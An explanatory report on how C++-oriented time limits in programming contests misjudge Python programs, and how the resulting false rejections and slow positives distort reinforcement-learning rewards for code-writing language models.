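# C++ time limits and Python programs in the training of language models on code

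## How contest problems became a training signal for Python code

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve set problems, and an automatic judge checks each program by running it on hidden tests. Every problem has a time limit, and the judge rejects any program that exceeds it on a test. Problem setters mostly choose the limit with C++ in mind, because C++ programs run fast and most serious contestants use the language. In the 2020s, developers of large language models began using the same problems and tests, and often the same limits, to train and evaluate models that write code. Those models mostly write Python, in which the same algorithm commonly takes ten times as long or more. A limit that suits C++ can therefore cause the judge to reject a correct Python program, and a model in training then learns from the wrong verdict.

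### How a judge reaches a verdict

A typical contest gives competitors 5 to 10 problems and about three hours, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early AI system for such contests. The paper's example is Backspace, a problem of medium difficulty from the contest site Codeforces. The program receives two strings, s and t, and must print YES if someone typing s could end up with t by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. The problem statement describes the input format, shows a small worked example and limits each string to 100,000 characters and all the strings in one test to 200,000 in total. A program may run for up to 2 seconds and use up to 256 MB of memory.

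The contestant submits source code, and the judge runs it on tests that the contestant has never seen. According to NWERC's *Kattis team guide*, written for a European regional contest, the Kattis judging system starts the program afresh for each test file, stops at the first error and accepts the program only if it passes every file. Under the judging notes for the North American rounds of ICPC, the main university contest, a program is rejected if it exceeds the time limit on any one file. The ICPC problems in *OJBench*, a benchmark for language models by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), have about 64 tests each on average.

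The contestant gets a short verdict. A list from the University of Otago is typical: accepted, wrong answer, run-time error (the program crashed), compile-time error, time limit exceeded (TLE) and a few others. Otago explains that a program that gets a TLE probably has an infinite loop, is stuck waiting for input or uses a naive algorithm. It doesn't mention that a good algorithm in a slow language can also get a TLE. Because the judge stops the program before it finishes, a TLE doesn't show whether the answer would have been right.

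### Why there is a limit, and how setters choose it

The time limit is meant to separate efficient algorithms from inefficient ones. O'Reilly's *Algorithm Runtime*, a textbook chapter, says its purpose is to keep "algorithmically naive solutions" from passing the tests. An algorithm's speed is usually measured by its time complexity, which describes how running time grows with the input size n and ignores constant factors. For n = 200,000, an O(n log n) method needs roughly 3.5 million steps and an O(n²) method needs 40 billion. On a machine that runs a billion simple steps a second, the first finishes in a few milliseconds and the second in 40 seconds, so a 2-second limit separates them easily. With only 100 items, both would finish almost instantly, so the setter needs large tests as well as a limit. *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (Shirafuji,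 Watanobe and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of a problem that calls for binary search, O(log n), where the judge rejects a linear search, O(n), even if its results are correct.

Setting a time limit is partly a matter of judgment. dario2994, who has set major rounds for Codeforces and its Japanese counterpart AtCoder, writes the optimal solution and, where appropriate, a naive one, then checks that the time limit and input bounds are reasonable. In a Codeforces thread that w0rth_it started about time limits, one commenter advised writing a C++ solution and setting the limit to at least twice its running time. w0rth_it also asked whether setters consider other languages. The reply was that it depends, and that considering only C and C++ is far more convenient than rewriting every solution and rebalancing the limit.

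Those are forum remarks, but Kattis has turned much the same habit into a formula. Under Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), the setter supplies trial programs along with the tests. Let T_ac be the running time of the slowest program that ought to pass, and T_tle that of the fastest program that ought to fail for slowness. By default the limit L must satisfy

2.0 × T_ac ≤ L and 1.5 × L ≤ T_tle.

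Suppose the slowest accepted solution takes 0.7 seconds. The time limit L must then be at least 1.4 seconds, which the format rounds up to 2. The fastest of the solutions meant to be too slow must take at least 3 seconds, or the package is in error. If the setter supplies no too-slow solution, the format treats T_tle as infinite, and nothing confirms that the limit rejects slow programs. The older version of Kattis' *Problem Package Format* allows this, because it requires one accepted solution but makes too-slow ones optional.

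Under the formula, the setter also chooses the language of the trial programs. If the good ones are all in C++, programs in a slower language get only the extra time from the factor of 2 and the rounding. UC Riverside guarantees students who use its course judge that a reasonable algorithm in C++ will fit the limit. It extends the limit for some other languages but doesn't make the same guarantee for them. Li and colleagues acknowledge in the AlphaCode paper that some of the harder problems can be solved only in faster languages such as C++.

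### Why the same algorithm runs slower in Python

Before a C++ program runs, a compiler translates it into machine instructions that the processor executes directly. CPython, the standard implementation of Python, translates the source only as far as an intermediate form called bytecode, which it then executes one instruction at a time, as Real Python's *PyPy* explains. To add two numbers, the interpreter has to look up the type of each, find the matching routine and produce an object to hold the result. Compiled C++ typically does the addition in one machine instruction.

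PyPy is another implementation of Python that compiles the most frequently run loops to machine code while the program is running. Its developers report that it is about three times faster than CPython 3.11 on average, on their own set of benchmarks. Compiling takes time, so long computations gain more than short ones. Aalto University's *Python*, a page for a programming course, recommends PyPy as usually the right choice but still tells students to expect a Python solution to be about 10 times slower than a C++ one. That figure is a rough estimate, and the actual factor varies a good deal between programs.

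Much of the variation comes from how much of the work the interpreter does itself. Many of Python's built-in functions, including those for sorting and summing, are compiled C code, and a program that uses them for its heavy work avoids much of the slowdown. In an example on Aalto's page, a program that reads a million numbers by calling Python's input function a million times, and adds them up, takes roughly 4 seconds. Reading the whole input in one call and then summing makes it about ten times faster. Both versions are O(n) and print the same total, but only the second would pass under a 2-second limit.

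NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, extends the same advantage to arithmetic. Its documentation compares a Python loop that multiplies two lists item by item with the single expression a * b on two arrays. The array expression runs the loop in compiled C, at close to C's speed. This helps when a program can apply one operation to a whole array, but much less when each step depends on the previous result, as in a graph search.

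Fast built-ins can also hide a poor algorithm. AlphaCode's Python program for the problem Backspace, which the paper prints as a correct solution, removes characters one at a time from the front of a list. CPython keeps a list's entries side by side in memory, so each removal shifts all the remaining entries. The program therefore takes O(n²) time in the worst case, although the problem has a linear solution. But the shifting happens in compiled code, so the slowdown is hardly noticeable except on very long strings.

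### From contest archive to reward

Contest archives attracted machine-learning researchers because every problem comes with a way to mark solutions automatically. For AlphaCode, Li and colleagues scraped problems, solutions and tests from Codeforces, merged them with earlier collections and released the result as CodeContests. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) counts about 13,300 problems in CodeContests and describes it as an early cornerstone of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its output.

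For code, the check is a set of tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, set out the usual procedure. The model writes several programs for the same problem, each of them a rollout. The tests run on every rollout, and the reward is 1 for a program that passes them all and 0 for any other. The training algorithm then makes programs like the successful ones more likely. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the strength and direction of that push for rollout i is its advantage,

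A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is the rollout's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) If 4 rollouts out of 16 pass, each of the 4 gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the other 12 about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

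The experiments in that paper used 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems per update, over 768 updates, or about 786,000 programs in one training run. Nobody could check that many by hand, so correctness is judged by tests alone. *CWM* (2025) describes an open-weights model trained with reinforcement learning on 81,000 coding problems. A program counts as correct there only if it passes all tests within the specified time and memory limits, so running too long is a failure just as printing the wrong answer is.

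Li and colleagues rewarded models for the share of tests passed, so a program that timed out on one large test would keep most of its reward. This partial credit did not reliably improve final results. With the model Qwen3-4B, pass@1 (the share of problems solved with a single sampled answer) was 44.2% under partial credit and 46.4% under the all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues also found that partial credit can reinforce brute-force programs, which time limits are meant to exclude.

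The procedure does not require Python, and the prompts in *CWM* name the language to use, but models tend to write Python when no language is specified. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from 2023–2024 a sample of CodeContests problems, three times each, without naming a language. Depending on the model, between 94% and 100% of the problems drew at least one answer in Python, and at most 19.5% drew one in C++. They note that Python has not historically been the most used language on GitHub, the main public store of code, so an even sample of GitHub should have produced a more balanced mix. They suspect that developers favor Python when they assemble training data or in later stages of training. This is an inference, since developers seldom disclose their data.

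Evaluation also favors Python. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, surveyed code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025 and counted 409 in Python, 229 in Java and 160 in C++, with some covering more than one language. For contest problems, Wang and colleagues observe that most evaluations use Python alone, while human contestants predominantly use C++. The preference for Python probably reinforces itself. Shirafuji and colleagues chose Python for their tests because the models they studied were most capable in it, and developers who want good scores on Python benchmarks have a strong reason to train in Python. Switching also takes work because, as *Agnostics* (2025) points out, every new language seems to require its own datasets, test software and training infrastructure. The paper proposes avoiding this work by judging programs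 only by their input and output, so that one checker can serve any language.

### Two ways for the verdict to go wrong

A false rejection occurs when a program with the right answers and an adequate algorithm fails only because of the time limit. The Codeforces user starkizard reported one from Round 643. A solution run under PyPy passed the preliminary tests but timed out on test 26 of the full set, and the same code rewritten in C++ ran without trouble. Such complaints are anecdotes from contestants with a stake in the result, but researchers see the pattern too. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), which tests language models on ICPC-style problems, treats Python results as supplementary because Python programs often time out even when the algorithm is correct.

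Another Codeforces user, divrthor345, whose program failed in Python and passed in C, argued that the limit should be long enough to admit every O(n) solution. But a longer limit also admits more slow positives, which are programs that the judge accepts because their answers are right, even though their algorithm is too slow. In the Kattis example above, the limit was 2 seconds and a slow program could take as little as 3, so doubling the limit to 4 seconds would let that program pass. A commenter in w0rth_it's thread gave the same warning about doubling, citing a quadratic program tuned to do a sixteenth of the usual work.

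In training, a false rejection denies the reward to a program with a sound algorithm, and a slow positive gives it to one whose algorithm is too slow. Whether a C++ time limit can be adapted to avoid both errors for Python programs depends on how much slower the setter's intended algorithm runs in Python, and on how large a gap in speed remains between it and the algorithms the setter wanted to exclude.

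## When one time limit can serve both languages

Python's slowdown and the speed gap between algorithms together give simple conditions for when one time limit can serve both languages. The arithmetic is original to this report, not a published result, but it uses timings from published measurements.

### A C++ limit applied to Python

Let t be the time that a C++ reference solution takes on the hardest test, and let the time limit be m·t, so that m is the slack the setter has left. A Python program with the same algorithm takes s·t, where s is its slowdown factor. It passes only if

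s ≤ m.

If t is 0.25 seconds and the limit is 1 second, m is 4. With a slowdown factor of 30, the Python program needs 7.5 seconds, so the judge stops it after 1 second, which is a false rejection.

A judge can give Python more time by multiplying the limit by k, which changes the condition to s ≤ k·m. The Aizu Online Judge, the Japanese site from which Shirafuji and colleagues took their problems, uses k = 4 for Python 3, so a 1-second limit becomes 4 seconds. The program in the example would still fail because it needs a multiplier of at least 7.5.

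The slack m varies widely between problems. Kattis' default formula guarantees an m of only 2, but an O(n log n) solution with n = 200,000 takes about 3.5 milliseconds at a nanosecond a step, so a 2-second limit gives an m of nearly 570. Real C++ steps often take longer than a nanosecond, so the true slack is smaller, but almost any Python version of that algorithm should still pass. False rejections are likely mainly where the C++ solution uses much of the time limit.

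### How much slower Python runs

Python is slowest relative to C++ on plain loops. In *Behind Python*, Licona-Luque, Bosques-Palomo and colleagues (2026) wrote five machine-learning algorithms from scratch in six languages, without numerical libraries, and checked that every version produced matching results. On average, CPython took about 315 times as long as C++. The factor ranged from about 150 for a genetic algorithm with many branches to about 470 for k-means clustering, which mostly repeats the same arithmetic. These factors are probably near the top of the range for contest programs, which tend to spend more of their time reading input and working with lists and dictionaries.

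The Computer Language Benchmarks Game's *Python 3 versus C++ g++* is a public comparison of programs for ten standard tasks. Python takes roughly 20 to 70 times as long as C++ on the loop-heavy tasks, but only about one or two times as long on tasks that rely on libraries or built-in text operations. To test input and output, USACO Guide, a training site for the USA Computing Olympiad, timed a program that reads about 10 MB of numbers and prints about 10 MB of running sums.

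| Work | Python (s) | C++ (s) | Slowdown factor | Timings from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 332 | 0.71 | 470 | Licona-Luque and colleagues |
| Genetic algorithm | 109 | 0.72 | 151 | Licona-Luque and colleagues |
| Simulating planets (n-body) | 372 | 5.15 | 72 | Benchmarks Game |
| Matrix arithmetic (spectral-norm) | 350 | 5.34 | 65 | Benchmarks Game |
| Permuting a short array (fannkuch-redux) | 944 | 37.9 | 25 | Benchmarks Game |
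| Generating random DNA text (fasta) | 39.0 | 1.85 | 21 | Benchmarks Game |
| Input and output, fast methods | 2.4 | 0.41 | 5.9 | USACO Guide |
| Building and walking trees (binary-trees) | 100 | 22.8 | 4.4 | Benchmarks Game |
| Input and output, simple methods | 18.9 | 5.8 | 3.3 | USACO Guide |
| Digits of pi (pidigits) | 1.40 | 0.72 | 1.9 | Benchmarks Game |
| Reversing DNA text (reverse-complement) | 4.96 | 6.55 | 0.8 | Benchmarks Game |

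The Benchmarks Game rows compare the fastest single-core programs that the site doesn't flag for hand-written vector instructions or similar tricks. Without these restrictions, the factors change, sometimes by a lot. The fastest C++ program for n-body, which the site flags, takes 2.15 seconds and raises the factor from 72 to 173. In reverse-complement, the Python program is faster than the unflagged C++ program but 6.5 times slower than the flagged one.

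The slowdown factor therefore depends on how well both the C++ and the Python programs are written. The clearest example is binary-trees, where the C++ program in the table is the slowest of eight on the site. The factor is 4.4 against that program but 29 against the most efficient one, which uses about 3.5 seconds of processor time. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) had 13 current language models write the same benchmark in seven languages, and the median Python program ran about 51 times longer than the median C++ program. This is probably the most relevant of the three figures for training, since language models wrote the programs in both languages.

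In the same experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 answered the Python version of n-body with a program that compiled C code and called it from Python. It ran 64 times faster than the next fastest Python program, which gives some idea of how much faster compiled code can be. Rua and colleagues left the program out of their speed rankings.

#### Input, sorting and heaps

As in Aalto's example, input handling alone can change the verdict. In USACO Guide's test, switching from `input` and `print` to Python's faster read and write functions cut the time from 18.9 seconds to 2.4. The slower Python version took 46 times as long as C++ with fast input and output, but the faster one took less than half as long as C++ with slow input and output.

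Python should be slower than C++ by only a small factor when sorting, because CPython's sort is compiled code, although comparing the items can take longer than moving them. In unusual cases, Python can even be faster. *Inflationary Constant Factors and Why Python is Faster Than C++* (2019) timed the built-in ordering of deeply nested objects, and C++17 fell further behind Python as the nesting grew deeper.

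Many shortest-path programs use a heap to pick the next node. In Python, the heap's speed depends on whether the programmer uses the standard library, because CPython's heapq module is written in C. *Python Code Generation for Isabelle/HOL* (2026) compared library data structures, including heapq, with Python code that a proof assistant had generated, and the generated code was 62 to 142 times slower on CPython. Some of that gap comes from the clumsy style of the generated code, so the slowdown would probably be smaller for people or language models that write their own heap.

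#### NumPy and PyPy

NumPy reduces Python's slowdown relative to C++ only when a program works on whole arrays. In tests from *Performance Comparison of Python Translators for a Multi-threaded CPU-bound Application* (2022), whole-array operations made a program 10 times faster than plain Python on average. Storing the data in NumPy arrays but handling the elements one at a time made it 2.9 times slower than plain Python, because each access had to convert a stored number into a Python object.

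PyPy helps most with the loops that CPython handles worst. A benchmark in *News faster CPython, JIT and 3.14*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, contains only loops, integer arithmetic and function calls, and PyPy ran it 25 times faster than CPython. That is close to an ideal case, and the average speedup on PyPy's own benchmarks is nearer 3 times. PyPy runs heapq as ordinary Python code, and in the 2022 tests it couldn't optimize NumPy arrays. *An Empirical Study on the Performance and Energy Usage of Compiled Python* (2025) tested PyPy and seven other alternatives to CPython, and found that the difference in speed varied between benchmarks but was consistent across two machines. Switching to PyPy therefore lowers Python's high slowdown factors more than its low ones, which reduces both their average and their spread.

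Newer versions of CPython narrow the gap with C++ only a little. In Miguel Grinberg's simple benchmarks, which Willison (2025) summarized, Python 3.14 ran about 27% faster than 3.13. With that speedup, a Python program that took 50 times as long as its C++ equivalent would take about 39 times as long.

### The condition for a multiplier to work

A multiplier has to let the good Python programs through without also admitting the slow ones. Let g be the number of times longer the slow algorithm takes than the intended one when both are in C++, on the largest test. Suppose that slowdown factors for Python programs run from s_min to s_max. The slowest good program takes s_max·t, and the fastest slow program takes g·s_min·t. With a Python limit of k·m·t, accepting every good program and rejecting every slow one requires

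s_max ≤ k·m < g·s_min.

Some value of k satisfies this only if

g > s_max / s_min.

The average slowdown does not appear in the condition. If every Python program were exactly 50 times slower than its C++ equivalent, multiplying the time limit by 50 would reproduce every C++ verdict. But if the spread of slowdowns exceeds g, a larger multiplier reduces false rejections only by adding slow positives.

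Using one limit for both languages, with no multiplier, is harder still. The limit must accept good Python programs, so m ≥ s_max, and reject slow C++ programs, so m < g. Together, these conditions require g > s_max. If slowdown factors range from 2 to 50, the algorithms' running times must differ by a factor of more than 50 with a shared limit, or more than 25 if Python has its own limit.

Take n = 200,000 and an intended O(n log n) algorithm, with logarithms to base 2. Against an O(n²) algorithm,

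g = n² / (n log n) = 200,000 / 17.6 ≈ 11,400,

which is far above 25 or 50. Even the entire range in the table, from 0.8 to 470, has a ratio of only about 600. Either a shared limit or a separate Python limit could reject quadratic programs safely.

Against an O(n√n) algorithm, which might split an array into blocks of about √n items,

g = √n / log n = 447 / 17.6 ≈ 25.4.

In theory this just exceeds 25, and a Python limit between 50t and 50.8t would work. That range is too narrow to use because measured running times vary. When Rua and colleagues submitted the same programs to the practice site LeetCode five times each, the longest reading was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and once 8.5 times. Step counts also don't reflect how long each step takes. Scanning a block of an array is fast, and if each step of the O(n√n) program takes half as long as a step of the intended one, g falls to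 about 13. In practice, a Python time limit can't separate the two algorithms when s runs from 2 to 50.

Adding Kattis' safety margins makes the requirement more realistic. If a setter applied Kattis' default formula to Python programs, its margins of 2 and 1.5 would together require g ≥ 3·s_max/s_min, or 75 in this example. Quadratic programs still exceed that easily, but O(n√n) programs fall short by a factor of three.

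The same formula shows why close competitors cause false rejections under an unadjusted C++ limit. To exclude the O(n√n) program in C++, the setter can allow a slack of at most g/1.5, or about 17. Even with that much slack, any Python program with a slowdown factor above 17 fails.

#### How large the spread is within one problem

The range from 2 to 50 is an assumption, and the condition depends on the range among programs for the same problem, not among all Python programs. The evidence on that narrower question is more encouraging than the table suggests. Rua and colleagues compared correct solutions by 13 models to 99 LeetCode problems. In the median problem, the slowest correct Python solution took only 2.12 times as long as the fastest. They had chosen problems on which human solutions differed widely in speed, so the low figure isn't the result of choosing problems whose solutions all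 run at similar speeds.

However, LeetCode solutions are functions that receive their data ready to use, and the timings exclude start-up. A contest program also has to read its input, and the choice of input method alone made a factor of 8 difference in USACO Guide's test. On the ten longer benchmark programs, the slowest correct solution took a median of 4.3 times as long as the fastest, across all seven languages. Weaker models, or models early in training, may well produce a wider spread.

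A single time limit is least likely to work when the efficient algorithm runs in interpreted loops and the slow one runs in compiled built-ins. AlphaCode's solution to Backspace, for example, was a slow algorithm that did its quadratic work inside a built-in list operation. When both programs use similar loops, their slowdown factors largely cancel and a much smaller g is enough.

A Python limit set separately for each problem could therefore probably separate the algorithms in most cases. This is harder with one multiplier for a whole judge or dataset, because the slack m also differs between problems. If s again runs from 2 to 50, a problem with m = 2 needs a multiplier of at least 25. With that multiplier, a problem with m = 10 gets a Python limit of 250t. A slow program with s = 2 exceeds that limit only if g is above 125, whereas g would only have to be above 25 if the limit were set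 for that problem alone.

### The size of the tests

The gap g is a property of the tests as well as the algorithms. With n = 1,000, log n is about 10 and the ratios shrink:

| Largest n | Slow algorithm | g, against n log n | Separable if s runs from 2 to 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | n² | 11,400 | Yes, easily |
| 200,000 | n√n | 25 | Not in practice |
| 1,000 | n² | 100 | Only on paper |
| 1,000 | n√n | 3.2 | No |

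The quadratic program with n = 1,000 meets the condition, and even Kattis' stricter version of it, but the times involved are tiny. At a billion steps a second, the intended algorithm takes 0.01 milliseconds in C++ and the quadratic one takes 1 millisecond. In Python, the slowest good program would take 0.5 milliseconds and the fastest quadratic program would take 2, plus the time the interpreter needs to start. Programming Language Benchmarks' *Codon VS Python benchmarks* (2024) reports 11 milliseconds for a tiny Python program, so the totals would be roughly 11.5 and 13 milliseconds. A judge can't reliably tell those apart, and with an ordinary limit of 1 second, even a quadratic program with a slowdown factor of 50 would pass, finishing in about 60 milliseconds.

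Small tests therefore produce slow positives whatever the multiplier, and tightening the limit does not fix the problem. This matters for training because the tests in contest datasets can be light. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests in a cleaned subset of CodeContests averaged 0.088 seconds.

Larger tests widen the gap, but they take longer to run and need larger input files. For O(n√n) against O(n log n), g reaches 75 only when n is about 2.6 million. The intended algorithm would then need about 55 million steps, which would take 2.8 seconds in Python at a slowdown factor of 50. An input of ten-digit numbers would be nearly 30 MB, about three times as large as the file in USACO Guide's test. A training pipeline would have to run tests like this on every rollout.

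Rua and colleagues had the same difficulty when choosing input sizes for their benchmark. They wanted C++ to run for about a second, long enough to measure its energy use, and Python to finish its repeated runs within 20 minutes. The standard sizes were too large for the slowest languages, and C++ finished small ones too quickly, so they tuned each size by hand. For binary-trees, they reduced the tree depth from 21 to 18.

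### What the errors do to a training update

Because GRPO compares rollouts within a group, a wrong verdict on one program also changes how the model learns from the others. Suppose that, under the all-or-nothing reward, 6 of 16 rollouts for one problem use the intended algorithm, 6 use brute force but are correct, and 4 give wrong answers.

| Programs the judge accepts | Advantage: efficient | Advantage: brute-force | Advantage: wrong |
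|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 efficient ones | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 6 efficient and 6 brute-force ones | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 3 of the 6 efficient ones | +2.08 for the 3 accepted, −0.48 for the other 3 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| The 6 brute-force ones | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

When the verdicts are accurate, the update makes the efficient programs more likely and all others less likely. If the limit is too short and all six efficient programs time out, the model learns nothing from the problem, even though those programs were more than a third of its attempts. Chambon and colleagues, who trained models with several kinds of time limit, warn that such limits "can cut the entire learning signal if not properly tuned".

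If the limit is too long, or the tests too small, the six brute-force programs pass as well. The model still learns to avoid wrong answers, but every accepted program now gets the same advantage, and for each efficient program that advantage is less than half what it is when brute force fails. The more common kind of program therefore gets more reinforcement in total. With nine brute-force programs and three efficient ones, three quarters of the positive reinforcement would go to brute force.

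Suppose that three of the six efficient programs read their input quickly and pass, while the other three call `input` for every line and time out. Training then pushes the model strongly toward the faster style, and it also penalizes the algorithm in the three rejected programs as if their answers had been wrong. Learning to read input quickly is useful in Python, but the reward is the same whether the input style or the algorithm caused the failure.

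The reversed verdicts in the last row can occur only when the separation condition fails. If g = 13, the figure for the O(n√n) program with fast steps, and that program runs mostly in compiled built-ins with a slowdown factor of 2, it takes 26t in Python. The intended algorithm, in interpreted loops with a factor of 50, takes 50t. Under a Python limit of 40t, the slow algorithm passes and the intended one fails, so the update trains the model to prefer the algorithm that the time limit was meant to exclude.

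## How contest judges and benchmarks set limits for Python

Few contest organizers or benchmark developers measure slowdown factors before they choose a time limit for Python. Organizers mostly keep the C++ limit, multiply it by a fixed number, or set a limit based on the running times of their own solutions. Benchmark developers often replace the contest's limit with a new one. Under all of these rules, the condition from the previous section applies, so a good Python program passes when its slowdown factor s is at most k·m, where m is the slack that the limit leaves for the C++ reference solution and k is the limit multiplier for Python.

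### One limit for every language

Codeforces and CSES, a Finnish practice site, give Python no extra time, according to USACO Guide. This makes k equal to 1, so a Python program has only the slack that the setter left for C++. In *Extended Time Limits*, the Codeforces user KadiyalaSaiManoj (2016) proposed factors that would keep a 2-second limit at 2 seconds for C and C++ but raise it to 4 for Java and 8 for Python. KadiyalaSaiManoj added that switching to PyPy would not solve the problem for Python 3 users, because its Python 3 version was then sometimes slower than the ordinary interpreter.

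ICPC's *Time Limits for the Contest Session* (2024), from the Latin American regionals, gives a single time limit for each of 12 problems. Nine of the limits are half a second and the longest is 5.5 seconds. A short limit doesn't necessarily put Python at a disadvantage, since the C++ solution may need only a few milliseconds. But a Python program with a slowdown factor of 50 meets a half-second limit only if the C++ version takes 10 milliseconds or less. Slow input also uses up a short limit quickly, since the slower program in Aalto University's example would read only 125,000 numbers in half a second.

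ICPC helps Python users by running their programs under the PyPy interpreter, which lowers s instead of raising k. It uses PyPy at its World Finals, and ICPC's *Python 3* (2025) gives the same setting for the North American qualifier.

A time limit checked with a Python solution is safe only for the interpreter that ran the solution. If a judge's solution takes 1 second under PyPy, it passes a 2-second limit. PyPy is about 3 times as fast as CPython on average, so the same code would take about 3 seconds under CPython and fail.

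Correct Python programs can also fail because of memory limits. At the World Finals, ICPC gives every language the same amount of memory, and the Python interpreter has to fit in it along with the program. Python's data also takes up more room. A list of a million different integers needs about 36 MB in CPython, while a C++ array of a million 32-bit integers needs 4 MB. Under the *Judging Notes* for ICPC's 2025 regional in Japan, a program that runs out of memory usually gets a run-time error, which a bug can also cause.

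#### What ICPC promises about Python

Organizers in Japan told contestants in *Judging Details 2021* (2022) that the judges had solved every problem in C++ and Java, but not necessarily in Python, and did not guarantee that they could all be solved in Python. The *Judging Notes* for 2025 instead state that the judges solved each problem in at least two of three language groups: C and C++, Java and Kotlin, and Python.

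Read literally, the newer rule treats Python the same as C++, because the judges' two languages could be Java and Python. In practice, the usual pair is probably C++ and Java. Python then benefits only indirectly, because a limit long enough for Java is somewhat longer than C++ needs, and Python programs can use the extra time too.

For the World Finals, ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) contain no assurance that any particular language is fast enough.

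### Contests that give Python more time

The USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) doubles the C++ time limit for Java and Python. USACO Guide gives the usual limits as 2 seconds and 4 seconds. USACO has four divisions, from Bronze up to Platinum, and its staff sometimes check that all three languages can earn full credit on Bronze and Silver problems. They don't guarantee it, and USACO Guide links to a Bronze problem that the staff did not expect Python programs to pass. According to the guide, Python is too slow for most Gold and Platinum problems.

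One Silver problem from January 2020, Wormhole Sort, shows how much the outcome can depend on the way a contestant writes the program. The task is to find the largest width w such that a group of cows can sort themselves using only wormholes at least w wide. USACO Guide compares five solutions:

| Solution | Running time | Result for that language |
|---|---|---|
| C++, repeated graph search | under 0.8 s | Passes |
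| Java, the official solution | over 3 s | Passes, with a 4 s limit |
| Python, comparable to the C++ | over the limit | Passes only the first five tests |
| Python, same approach after tuning | about 3.8 s | Passes narrowly |
| Python, merging groups of cows | about 1 s | Passes easily |

The comparable Python program failed even though it had twice the C++ time limit. Because it uses the same approach as the accepted C++ program, this is a false rejection. With a 2-second C++ limit and a C++ solution that takes just under 0.8 seconds, m is about 2.5 and k·m is about 5. The tuned program has a slowdown factor of about 4.75, so it barely passes.

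The fastest Python program sorts the wormholes once with Python's built-in sort, from widest to narrowest, and then merges groups of cows that can reach each other. This method and the repeated search both take roughly n log n time, so it is faster mainly because it makes one pass in interpreted code instead of many. USACO Guide classes the data structure it uses as a Gold topic, so a Silver contestant who knows only the Silver material has to use the slower search, which they can tune.

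The Swiss Olympiad in Informatics (SOI) uses a larger multiplier. According to Huber's *Python on the SOI Grader*, Python programs get four times the time and twice the memory, so limits of 1 second and 256 MB become 4 seconds and 512 MB. Contestants can choose CPython or PyPy, and SOI recommends PyPy. SOI also guarantees that Python can earn full points on every task in its finals, even though it selects a team for the International Olympiad, which doesn't support Python.

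The Aizu Online Judge also multiplies the time limit by 4, but it raises the memory limit more, by a factor of 5. For the first exercise in its introductory course, ITP1_1_A, Shirafuji and colleagues give the memory limits as 131 MB in C++ and 655 MB in Python 3. Both factors come from the site's general settings for Python, so they are the same however much computation a problem needs.

CodeChef, an Indian contest site, has also had a separate limit for Python. In an old forum thread, *Time limit for Python not being used for Python 3*, users suspected that the judge was applying it only to Python 2. A published multiplier helps only if the judge applies it to the version of Python that people use. One user in the thread rewrote the input and output code of another user's program and cut its time from 10.94 seconds to 5.69, although the two runs also used different versions of Python. The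 thread is too old to establish CodeChef's present rule.

These multipliers are small compared with the slowdown of about 51 times that Rua and colleagues measured in programs written by language models. The table shows how fast the C++ solution must be for a Python program with that slowdown to pass.

| Judge | k for Python | Share of the limit that the C++ solution may use | On a 2 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
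| Codeforces, CSES | 1 | 2% | 39 ms |
| USACO | 2 | 4% | 78 ms |
| Aizu, SOI | 4 | 8% | 157 ms |

Many contest problems meet these conditions, because setters often allow far more time than C++ needs. A multiplier of 2 or 4 makes a difference only when a Python program needs more time than the C++ limit but no more than 2 or 4 times that limit.

SOI guarantees that at least one Python program can earn full points on each task. This guarantee probably helps contestants more than SOI's multiplier, which alone would not ensure that any Python program can pass. The guarantee implies that k·m is at least the slowdown factor of the fastest Python version, but ruling out false rejections requires k·m to be at least s_max, the factor of the slowest good version. On Wormhole Sort, k·m lies between these two factors, since one Python program passes in a quarter of the limit and another fails.

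Python programs can also lose their extra time when a problem moves to another site. The olympiad problem archive oj.uz says on its *Olympiads Batch* page that, unlike the official contest, it gives no additional time or memory to Python or Java. The 2-second limit on that page is therefore all the time a Python program gets on oj.uz, while the contest allowed more. Anyone who copies the limit without the contest's rules leaves out that extra time.

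### Limits derived from the judges' own solutions

Kattis applies the time limit from its formula to every language, with no multiplier for Python. A problem setter who wants Python to pass can include a Python solution among the programs that the judge should accept, and the limit then rises to fit it.

C++ programs get the extra time as well. Suppose the intended algorithm takes 0.2 seconds in C++ and 3 seconds in Python, and a slow algorithm takes 5 seconds in C++. If the package contains only the intended C++ solution, the default formula in the 2023 draft gives a limit of 1 second, and both the slow program and the Python solution fail by a wide margin. If the setter adds the Python solution, the limit becomes 6 seconds. The slow C++ program then passes, and Kattis' check reports an error because a program meant to fail must take at least 9 seconds.

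The setter can then speed up the Python solution, enlarge the tests or leave Python out. The 2023 draft also lets the setter restrict a problem to a list of languages, so Python users at least know in advance. Deleting the slow program from the package would also remove the error, but programs that slow would still run within the limit.

If the slowest accepted solution is a Python program with slowdown factor s, then under the draft's safety margins of 2 and 1.5 the slow C++ algorithm must take at least 3·s times as long as the intended one. In the example, s is 15, so this ratio, the gap g, would have to be at least 45, but it is only 25.

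In the older version of the format, Kattis gives a default time multiplier of 5 and a safety margin of 2, so the limit is five times the slowest accepted solution and a slow program should take twice as long as the limit. If all the solutions are in C++, a Python program with a slowdown factor of up to 5 passes, compared with 2 under the draft's minimum. Supporting Python deliberately is harder than under the draft, however, because if the setter includes a Python solution, g must be at least 10·s, or 150 in the example.

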